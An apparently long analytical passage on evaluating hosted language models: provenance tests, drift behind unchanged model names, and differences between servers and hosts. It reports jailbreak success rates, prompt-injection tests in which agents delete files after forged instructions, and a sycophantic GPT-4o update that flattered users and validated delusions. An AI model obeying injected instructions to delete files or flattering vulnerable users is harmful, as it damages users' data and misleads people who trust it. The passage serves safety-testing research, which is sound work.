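Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that two models choose. The tester sends both the same short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation, since nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity between a suspected parent f and a suspected child g is the share of T prompts on which they choose the same token:

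μ(f, g) = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T

Unrelated models agree fairly often, so no fixed value of μ indicates descent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure how often g agrees with several control models unrelated to it. They conclude that g derives from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

They tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the pairs the test flagged as parent and child, 90–95% really were (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true pairs (recall). They warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a true parent and that similar training data can produce a false one.

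The choice of controls determines what a positive result means. Suppose a tester suspects that Fable 5.1 descends from Fable 5 and uses models from OpenAI and Google as controls. Fable 5.1 would probably agree most with Fable 5 even if Anthropic had trained it from scratch, since one company's models are likely to share data and methods. A Claude model from a separate training run would be a better control, but outsiders don't know which models qualify.

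*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions. Its name comes from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variants to work out which scribe copied from whom. The tester picks questions to which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer, even when the options are reordered, and which few unrelated models get wrong in the same way. The score is the share of trials in which the suspect model gives that same wrong answer.

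Carefully chosen questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as Qwen-2.5-7B on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did on 21. On 40 selected questions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. A positive result is more trustworthy when descent was already plausible. If half of a tester's suspects are related to the source, about 99% of positives are correct (0.878 / (0.878 + 0.01)). If the tester screens a large collection in which one model in a hundred is related, about 47% are correct ((0.01 × 0.878) / (0.01 × 0.878 + 0.99 × 0.01)).

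To select the questions, the tester needs the source model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues assume the tester controls the source model. Anthropic could use the method to check whether a competitor had built on Claude, but an outsider couldn't use it in this form to check whether Fable 5.1 came from Fable 5.

### A test that shared data cannot fool

Kuditipudi and colleagues criticise methods that use similar outputs as evidence that one model descends from another. They found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. They instead test for a trace of the order of a model's training examples.

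Models retain examples from late in training better than early ones. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so a model from another training run could match the order only by chance, even if that run used exactly the same documents. The tester takes many of the suspected parent's training examples, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. The correlation should be near zero if the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, so a clearly positive correlation is evidence that the suspect depends on that run.

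Because the shuffle was random, the test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the suspect were independent of the run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower. The test can also distinguish pythia-6.9b-deduped from the similarly named pythia-6.9b, because the deduped model's training order correlates with its own probabilities but hardly at all with those of pythia-6.9b.

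This is the strongest of the published tests and the hardest for an outsider to run, because it requires the training examples in the order they were used in training, and developers of closed models don't publish those. Anthropic could run the test on its own models but doesn't need to, because it can look up how it made them.

### Forty one-word answers

Parikh's method has the narrower aim of identifying which known model is responding, and it needs only ordinary access to the model. The tester sends prompts such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats a few unusual ones. One model might return "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most others return "lavender".

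Parikh put 96 such questions to 94 models, eight times each, and counted the answers. A new set of answers gets a score for each of the 94 models, and the highest score wins. For model m, the score is the sum over all answers of

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where n is how often m gave that answer before, N is how many answers m has on record for that question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out completely.

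Suppose V is 20 and one model said "petrichor" in 6 of its 8 recorded answers, while another never did. The fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so an answer of "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by guessing. With all 96 questions, accuracy rose to 98.4%, and every remaining mistake confused two models of the same family. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

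The method always picks a model from its list, so it gives an unlisted model the name of the listed model it most resembles. Parikh has not tested a way to detect such cases.

Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5. Its closest match is Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and Qwen3's closest match is Palmyra X5. Palmyra's answers to each question were on average about ten times as probable under Qwen3's record as under the next candidate's. An earlier study by Bruckner, using a different measure, found that the two models' answers differed about as much as two halves of one model's answers do. Parikh concludes that the two answer alike but that this doesn't prove descent, which seems right. Descent from Qwen3 is still the obvious suspicion, and since Qwen3's weights are public, someone could test it further with *Stemma*.

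A model's settings can also change which model its answers match. Several hosts of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave answers that matched K2.5. When Parikh switched reasoning off at these hosts, the three that could be scored matched the earlier Kimi K2 best, with K2.5 second. The weights presumably stayed the same, so the setting changed the match. A test of what K2.5 descends from could therefore give different results depending on whether reasoning was on.

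### Why the ancestry of closed models stays open

The tests that could provide strong evidence need logits or training records that vendors of closed models don't release. Outsiders can only test for resemblance, and two models can resemble each other without sharing any weights.

One way this happens is distillation, in which a developer collects many responses from one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) on them. The student picks up the teacher's habits, possibly including its unusual one-word answers and characteristic mistakes, so a similarity test could wrongly identify the teacher as the student's parent. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude into competing models.

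Distillation might even affect the test that uses training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that text written by a model carries a detectable trace of its training run, so a student trained on enough of that text could inherit the trace. The test would then correctly detect that the student depends on the teacher's training run, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the student started from the teacher's weights.

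The same problem arises within one company. Anthropic states in both Fable system cards that the training data included synthetic data from other models, but it doesn't name those models. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on text written by Fable 5, the two would resemble each other even if Fable 5.1 had started from random weights.

A shared weakness doesn't establish that one model was built from another either. A jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro may have inherited the weakness through V3.2's weights, or DeepSeek may have trained a new model on similar safety data that had the same gap.

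A negative result would be just as hard to interpret. Frontier models undergo extensive training after pretraining, which could erase a model's resemblance to its parent model. The published error rates come mostly from much smaller models with lighter fine-tuning. Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test.

### Wording for an unknown lineage

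A careful report can match its wording to what the evidence establishes:

| What the writer knows | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| Only names and release dates | "Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after Fable 5. The training section of its system card names no parent model." |
| The vendor states that the weights are the same | "According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the difference comes from the safeguards or settings." |
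| The vendor names a base model | "According to Writer, Palmyra x6 started from GLM-5.2." |
| A similarity test favours one candidate | "Among the models compared, Palmyra X5 answers most like Qwen3 235B. Descent, distillation or shared data could explain this." |

Verbs can also imply that one model descends from another. "Fable 5.1 lost some of its resistance to persuasion" implies that the model once had that resistance, which is true only if it descends from Fable 5 or a close relative. "Attacks using persuasion succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5" doesn't imply descent. A writer who wants to suggest a cause can add, "Changes to the weights, changes to the safeguards and the newer attacker model could each have contributed."

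## Change over time behind an unchanged name

A vendor can change a hosted system without changing its name. Older safety results may then no longer apply, and customers have no new release name to show them that something has changed.

### What counts as drift

Let P_t(y | x) be the probability that an endpoint returns response y to input x at time t. The input covers everything the tester sends, including earlier messages, tool definitions and decoding settings. The endpoint is stationary for x between times t and t′ if

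P_t(y | x) = P_t′(y | x) for every y

Temporal non-stationarity, or drift, means that this equality fails for at least one response. Nearly every endpoint drifts all the time under this strict definition, because batching slightly shifts the probabilities. Testers therefore look for larger, longer-lasting changes.

They rarely compare whole distributions. Usually they compare a rate, such as

ASR_t(x) = Σ_y J(y) P_t(y | x)

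where J(y) is 1 if the judge counts response y as a successful attack and 0 if not. The rate changes if the vendor changes P, but also if the tester edits the script (x) or replaces the judge (J). Only the first of these is drift.

A rate may also stay almost the same while the underlying responses change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of GPT-3.5 the same medical exam questions. Accuracy differed by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of the answers were different, because the newer version corrected some of the older version's mistakes and made new ones.

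### Switches, slopes and mixtures

In an abrupt switch, the vendor replaces one system with another, and P_t has one form before that moment and a different form after it. Gradual movement comes from many small steps, for example if a vendor retrains a safety classifier every few days. A third kind of drift needs no change to any model. If several shards answer under one name, the tester sees a weighted average of them:

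P_t(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(t) P_k(y | x)

Here w_k(t) is the share of requests that goes to shard k at time t. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time on one shard and 40% on another. If the weaker shard handles 10% of requests, the measured rate is 8.5%. If its share grows to 50%, the measured rate rises to 22.5%, although neither shard has changed.

The same formula describes a staged rollout, so a single switch of model can look gradual from outside. For example, OpenAI rolled out a flattering GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 29 April the withdrawal was complete for free users but not for paying ones, so for part of that day two people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT could get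 different models.

Outsiders also know the cause in this case, which is rare. OpenAI had given too much weight in training to immediate "thumbs up" ratings from users. OpenAI says the resulting model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised OpenAI's account, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had had five major updates since its launch.

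The size of the effect is less clear. Users' complaints drew attention to the update, but they are no substitute for running the same prompts before and after it.

Even with fixed prompts, testing on only two dates can't show whether an endpoint changed suddenly or gradually. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. Tests every few weeks over that period might have given 78%, 77%, 79%, 32% and 31%, which suggests a sudden change, or 78%, 66%, 55%, 43% and 31%, which suggests gradual change or a staged rollout.

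### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The first and last of those figures are real. They come from a study by Chen and colleagues that made drift in hosted language models a research topic. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. One task used 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly. The researchers sent each question plainly and then inside a popular role-play jailbreak, and recorded how often the models answered directly.

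| Model and version | Plain question | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4 improved on both measures. GPT-3.5 seemed to get slightly worse on plain questions, but the difference is six questions out of 100 and could be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's update made it more robust to jailbreaks, but their data support a narrower claim because they tried only one. That jailbreak had the most votes in a large public collection, so it was an obvious one for OpenAI to train against.

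Critics objected that some of the declines in the study came from answer format or test design rather than a loss of ability. The study's own figures support this. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming, although the first pair of figures alone would suggest it had become much worse.

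The arithmetic result has a similar problem. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version labelled nearly every number composite, so it scored about the same as always answering "composite" would. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version wrote out its steps, but the June version's replies averaged four characters. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the fall came from the June version not following the instruction.

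The objection weakens the safety results much less. The researchers labelled the responses to the sensitive questions by hand according to whether they gave a direct answer, and a formatting mark does not turn a refusal into an answer. Changes in behaviour also matter in themselves, since software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June.

On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so random variation alone doesn't explain the difference between versions.

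The study is also limited as evidence of drift, because Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered through its API at the time of their tests. The results indicate what a customer would experience if OpenAI moved an alias from the March version to the June one, but they are not evidence that either snapshot changed after its release.

### Building a longer series

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from a project also called JailbreakRadar, tested 17 jailbreak methods, including the same role-play prompt, which succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4. Placing this result after Chen and colleagues' figures of 78% in March and 31% in June could make it look as if OpenAI had repaired a weakness and then let most of it return.

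The two studies can't be combined in this way. Chu and colleagues wrote their own 160 questions, many of which were milder. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 38% of these without any jailbreak, compared with the 5% and 21% that Chen and colleagues found. Chu and colleagues also used a different judge, a language model that applied three criteria and agreed with human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640 responses. They list their target as `gpt-4`, without a date, so its version could change.

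A team that repeats its own test avoids the first two problems. Chu and colleagues measure attack performance over time, among other properties, and their design suits this because the questions, judge and attack methods can all stay the same between rounds. Their margins also indicate how large a change must be to deserve attention. The margin is 4 percentage points for the role-play prompt on GPT-4, but 11 for an attack that splits a request into fragments. A ten-point change would therefore be notable for the role-play prompt but not for the fragment attack.

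As with comparisons between releases, each round also needs freshly generated attacks, because the vendor may have blocked only the old wordings.

### One ChatGPT name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* studies how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 fixed opening messages. Graders marked each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

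Given the same openings, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in mid-August 2025, but in early October the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor. The August results came from the public benchmark SpiralBench, and the October results came from a test based on it.

Results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` hardly differed between the two dates. That makes a change in the test a less likely explanation, since a gentler simulated user or a more lenient judge should have improved this older model's scores too. But in October, human graders gave `chatgpt-4o-latest` 12.7 points per turn for bad behaviour and 0.3 for good, scores so extreme that a modest change in the test might not have shown up.

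The size of the reversal is uncertain, and the model may have changed less than the totals suggest. A GPT-5 snapshot judged the conversations from both dates. When two people graded the October conversations, good behaviour still outweighed bad, but by a factor of about 2.6, a much smaller margin than in the snapshot's grades. Each date also has only 14 conversations. The simulated user had instructions to follow the assistant's lead, so a small difference in an early reply could grow over the remaining turns.

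OpenAI documents `gpt-5-chat-latest` as an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the change may have occurred because OpenAI pointed the alias to a different snapshot. Kirgis and colleagues argue that safety tests are of little use when a system can change so much while its version stays the same. But their result doesn't establish that a fixed snapshot would be equally unstable, because the version behind an alias can change.

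The result may not apply to ChatGPT either. In the October tests, GPT-4o showed more bad behaviour through the API than on the website (12.7 points per turn against 7.4), even though OpenAI presents the API name as a way to study the website's model.

### When the script changes as well

Leong's prompt injection tests showed some of the largest differences between dates. Each figure below is the share of trials in which the agent deleted files.

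| Model | Earlier window | Later window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% (July 2026) | 0% (19 August) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (July) | 24.2% (14 August), 9.3% (16 August) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.7% (June) | 0% (August) |

Most of these figures come from about 150 trials, too many for sampling noise to explain the larger changes. But Leong warns that the windows also differ in their scripts, prompt wording or whole campaigns, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. For GPT-5.4, both the script and the wording changed between July and August.

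Other results in the same paper indicate how much the script alone could matter. GPT-4.1-mini's 0% in August comes from 2,414 trials of one kind of test. On 14 August, in a test that used forged authority, the same model deleted files in 97% to 99% of valid trials, so the 0% does not show that OpenAI had fixed the model. GPT-5.4's zero also needs caution, because on 5 October it deleted files in all 150 trials of yet another version of the test. OpenAI could have improved the model and then undone the improvement, but a difference in wording explains the three results at least as well.

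Failed calls can also look like drift. In three sessions on 14 August, GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 148 of 150, 146 of 150 and 92 of 93 valid trials. In a fourth session that day, every call failed. If Leong had counted those failures as trials without a deletion, the deletion rate would have appeared to fall from 99% to 0%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Leong makes a better comparison over time by rerunning the saved script of an earlier experiment on 7 October, with the same prompts, tools and output limits. In some trials, the script instructed the model to examine a planted record before acting. GPT-4.1-mini barely changed, deleting files in 150 of 150 trials with the instruction, compared with 149 originally. The instruction had become much more effective for two other models. It had originally reduced deletions by 67.3% for GPT-5.5 and 16.8% for GPT-5.4, but in October neither model deleted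 anything when given the instruction.

The GPT-5.5 result is weak evidence of a change, since 95 of the 150 original trials had failed with API errors, and Leong declines to attribute the difference to drift. GPT-5.4's change is harder to dismiss. Because the script was held fixed, it is reasonable to suspect a change at OpenAI, though exclusions from the original data or a change at the gateway could also have contributed.

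### A function that failed the next day

Software developers face the same problem when they build products on hosted models. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days.

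Chishti and colleagues suggest that a silent infrastructure change was responsible, and note that Anthropic had documented three bugs that affected Sonnet 4 in 2025. But chance is an equally good explanation. If the model's function passes 90% of the time and a tester runs the prompt three times a day, three passes on one day and at least one failure on the next will occur about 20% of the time even if nothing has changed. With 25 prompts and several models, a tester should expect a few such reversals. Chishti and colleagues also report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

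They also cite the fall in GPT-4's runnable code as drift "without any version change", although Chen and colleagues had compared two versions.

They propose that customers write down what a model must do for their product, test each update against those rules and block any update that fails. This works when the customer chooses which version to call, but a customer can't block a change that the vendor makes behind the same name. Rerunning the tests could reveal the change afterwards, and the customer could then rewrite the prompts or switch to another model.

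To separate such a change from chance, a tester needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change their tests could detect. In Kaplan's own tests of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, the unmodified model gave 2.8 percentage points fewer answers that counted as safe on a later server instance (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6), which looks like a small but real decline. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, the difference shrank to 0.3 points.

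Kaplan also found that a test can completely miss a real change. The same model was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the first one's rate of safe answers was only 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. A tester who finds no drift with reasoning on therefore can't assume there is none for customers who switch it off.

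### Which cases isolate time

The table ranks the cases by how well each isolates a change over time under one name, starting with the best.

| Case | Reason to suspect a real change | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | OpenAI confirms the dates and has explained the cause | How large the effect was on fixed prompts |
| `gpt-5-chat-latest`, August to October 2025 | Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal with the same openings and judge, and a second model hardly moved | Size of the change, and whether OpenAI moved the alias |
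| GPT-5.4 with a saved script, 2026 | Leong sent the same prompts about three months apart | Exclusions from the original data, and the gateway |
| Leong's measurement windows | Differences of up to 100 percentage points | Scripts, wording and campaigns also changed |
| Sonnet 4's database function | One function passed and then failed | Chance explains it equally well |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Large differences on the same questions | The study compares two snapshots, so it does not test for change in either |

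The table lists GPT-4o first because the vendor confirmed that the model changed, which removes any doubt in a way that no outside test in the table can. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison is more useful for measuring how much behaviour changed. The 2023 study is last only because it addresses a different question, and its evidence that two versions of GPT-4 differed is stronger than most of the evidence listed above it.

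OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, and `gpt-5-chat-latest` is an alias that the company can point to a different model, though it may not have done so between the two tests. Neither of these two best cases involves a dated snapshot, and none of the six shows that a dated snapshot became easier or harder to jailbreak while its identifier stayed the same. A customer who calls a dated snapshot avoids the best-documented source of drift, but the parts around the model can still change.

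## Differences between servers answering to the same name

A customer who calls a dated snapshot doesn't choose which server handles the request. If a vendor's servers behave differently, two testers can get different attack success rates from the same model name on the same day. A tester whose requests move from one server to another can also mistake the difference for a change in the model.

### One attack, two fingerprints

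The clearest case comes from an experiment in which Leong sent GPT-4.1 the same forged instruction to delete files 200 times under a permissive system prompt. The agent called the delete tool in 17 trials, or 8.5%. Each response carried a backend fingerprint, and sorting the trials by fingerprint splits that average in two:

| Fingerprint | Deletions | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 126 | 0.8% |
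| Second | 16 | 74 | 21.6% |

If the gap were due to chance and the fingerprint made no difference, the 17 deletions would fall at random among the 200 trials. The second fingerprint appeared in 37% of the trials, so it should have had about 6 of the deletions, but it had 16.

If C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n, the chance that exactly 16 of the 17 deletions fall on the second fingerprint is

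C(74, 16) × C(126, 1) / C(200, 17) ≈ 0.00000046

The chance that all 17 do is C(74, 17) / C(200, 17), or about 0.00000001. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of about 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million. This is Fisher's exact test. The two-sided p-value is the same, because no outcome in the opposite direction is as unlikely as the one observed.

Even if this gap were the most extreme of 1,000 comparisons, multiplying the p-value by 1,000 would still leave it at about 0.0005. Such a correction is relevant because Leong looked at many models and fingerprints, and the largest gap among many can be large by luck. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 31 percentage points.

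The test doesn't establish why the two groups differ. The router assigned the trials to servers, possibly not at random. If the first fingerprint appeared mostly in early responses and the second mostly in late ones, something else could have changed in between, though Leong describes both fingerprints as in service at the same time. The calculation treats the trials as independent, which they may not be if a server reuses stored work from one request to the next. Leong's requests also went through a gateway that can reach one model by several routes, so the two fingerprints might belong to different hosts of GPT-4.1.

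The experiment's other three conditions cannot show whether the gap recurs, because GPT-4.1 deleted nothing in them. Leong also reports rates by fingerprint for all four conditions combined, which range from 0.4% to 11.7%. These rates are lower because they include the three conditions with no deletions.

GPT-5.2 is a weaker case. It deleted files in 2 of 150 trials in one run and 14 of 150 in another on the same day. That difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003). Leong attributes it to shards but reports no fingerprints for the two runs, so it could have another cause.

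Servers with the same model name don't always differ in ways that matter. In July, Leong ran GPT-4.1-mini in five sessions a few minutes apart, and it deleted files in all 50 attack trials of every session.

### Fingerprints that served different tests

GPT-4.1-nano seems to show a larger difference. In August 2026, its deletion rates under three fingerprints were 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5%, a range of 47 percentage points.

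This is not evidence about the servers, because each of Leong's 11 test conditions ran under only one of the three fingerprints. Suppose every server deletes files 80% of the time in an easy condition and 35% of the time in a hard one. If one fingerprint happened to serve the easy condition and another the hard one, their rates would differ even if the servers were identical. More trials would estimate that gap more precisely, but would not show whether the servers or the conditions caused it.

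GPT-4.1-mini's three fingerprints that month had rates of 4.1%, 27.1% and 50.0%, but these rates also came from tests under different conditions, and the last is based on 22 trials.

This can easily happen when a tester runs conditions one after another while the vendor is replacing or rebalancing servers. The GPT-4.1 comparison avoids this problem because it used the same attack and system prompt for both fingerprints.

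### Moving traffic without changing a server

Leong's two rates for GPT-4.1 indicate how far an endpoint's rate could move if the vendor only shifted traffic between shards. If w is the share of requests that go to the first fingerprint, the overall deletion rate is

w × 0.8% + (1 − w) × 21.6%

| Share on first fingerprint | Share on second fingerprint | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5.0% |
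| 63% (Leong's trials) | 37% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 17.4% |

The rate more than triples from the first row to the last. The change equals the share of traffic that moves multiplied by the gap between the servers. Here, that is 0.6 × 20.8, or 12.5 points.

A tester who sent 200 attacks before the move and 200 after it would expect about 10 deletions in the first set and 35 in the second. A standard significance test would give a p-value below 1 in 10,000. The endpoint's behaviour would have changed, and customers would face a higher risk, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI had retrained the model or weakened its safeguards.

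The problem can be worse for a single tester because some routers are "sticky", meaning they tend to keep sending one user's requests to the same server. A tester might then reach only the first server on Monday and only the second on Friday, and see the rate jump from 0.8% to 21.6% even though the vendor's overall split of traffic had not changed.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Vendors rarely explain faults that affect only some of their servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an exception. It describes three bugs that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on each.

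The first bug was in routing. On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of up to a million tokens. At first, only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine load-balancing change, and two days later the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour.

The share was much smaller on other platforms that sold the same model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two testers who compared Sonnet 4 on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own API that weekend would have sampled different mixtures of servers.

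About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if only a constant 0.8% of requests were misdirected, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. Anthropic's routing was also sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor responses repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

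The other two bugs involved TPUs. One was a faulty setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in it. The other bug could exclude the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

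Anthropic had far better access to its servers than any outsider but still took weeks to find the causes. Its routine evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random.

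Anthropic describes a general drop in quality but gives no figures for refusals or jailbreaks. A bug that drops the most probable token could plausibly weaken refusals, since a response that starts differently may continue differently, but this is speculation.

A jailbreak test might well have missed such an effect. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on healthy servers and 10% of the time on faulty ones. With 0.8% of traffic on the faulty servers, the overall success rate would be 2.06%, and even at the 16% peak it would be only 3.3%. An overall rate can therefore hide a serious fault on a few servers, though a shift in traffic can also look like a change to the model.

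Users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026, but the cause was different. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products and states that the API was unaffected. Testing the API would therefore not have revealed the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule.

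### The same open-weight model from different hosts

Differences can be larger when several companies host one open-weight model, because each makes its own decisions about software, number formats and limits.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted language model services in the last three months of 2025. They argue that a model's name is too vague to identify what a customer is buying, and define a service by its model version, host, interface, context limit, price, speed and reliability, and by the time of measurement.

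Hosts charged similar prices for popular models, usually close to the developer's own, but differed widely in speed. The share of unusually slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Several models also responded faster at the end of the study than in their first week.

Two of the differences could affect a safety test. Hosts set different context limits for the same model, so a long multi-turn attack that fits on one host may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety. Some hosts also returned an empty response or an error message with a status code that normally signals success. Test software that checks only this code could count these failures as refusals.

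The study has limits as evidence about behaviour because Li and colleagues did not test whether hosts gave equivalent answers. They also warn that a matching name doesn't prove that two hosts run the same weights. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. AI Ping routes customers to hosts, so the company benefits if customers believe that hosts differ.

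### Gemma answering as Llama

Parikh did compare answers, using OpenRouter, a forwarding service that normally picks the host itself but lets customers choose one. Parikh sent the one-word questions described earlier to each of 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models. At 92 of them, the answers best matched the model that the host claimed to serve.

The most striking exception was an endpoint listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers best matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The bill supported this. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same message produces a different token count on each. Parikh sent three messages and compared the billed input tokens:

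| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick at other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asks for any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asks for its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Two of the endpoint's three replies to the last question also gave its name as Gemma 4. Such replies are weak evidence alone, but here three independent clues support the same conclusion. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October 2026 the endpoint was no longer listed.

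This affected customers who had never chosen that host. When Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without pinning them to a host, OpenRouter billed four with token counts that matched the suspect endpoint's. Ten requests are too few to estimate the share well (the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%), but only about 0.5% of the answers Parikh had collected under the same name in July and September seemed to come from Gemma. A tester who ran a fixed set of jailbreaks then, and again when Parikh sent the ten requests, could have found a large change in "Llama 4 Maverick" even though Meta's model had not changed.

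Outright substitution was rare in the audit, but smaller differences were common. Twenty-two of the 96 endpoints answered significantly differently from other hosts of the same model, though 18 of those still matched the claimed model best. Reasoning settings caused some of these differences, and hidden text could cause others. Nineteen endpoints billed for more input than was usual for the same message elsewhere, and 15 of those matched the claimed model, so they may have been adding a system prompt. These results concern companies that compete to host open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's own servers differ.

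### Routes that deviate only some of the time

A single audit can miss a host that occasionally serves the wrong system. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each host's service as a random process. In each window of time, the router may select a different server, number format or policy, and the tester sees only what is in use then.

They compare a host with a trusted reference, usually the developer's own API. Let L_b be the distance between the host's and the reference's response distributions in window b, with 0 meaning that they are identical. Two quantities then describe the host:

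A = E[L_b]

X(m) = E[max(L_1, …, L_m)] − A

A is the average deviation. X(m) is how much worse than average a customer should expect the worst of m windows to be.

Two hypothetical hosts can both have an average deviation of 0.1 but differ in X(10). The first deviates by 0.1 in every window, so its X(10) is 0, because no window is worse than any other. The second matches the reference exactly in 90% of windows and deviates by 1 in the rest. Its chance of at least one bad window in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so its X(10) is 0.65 − 0.1, or 0.55. An attacker who can retry over several days would much prefer the second host, provided that its bad windows are also less safe. A tester who visits the second host once has a 90% chance of finding no deviation.

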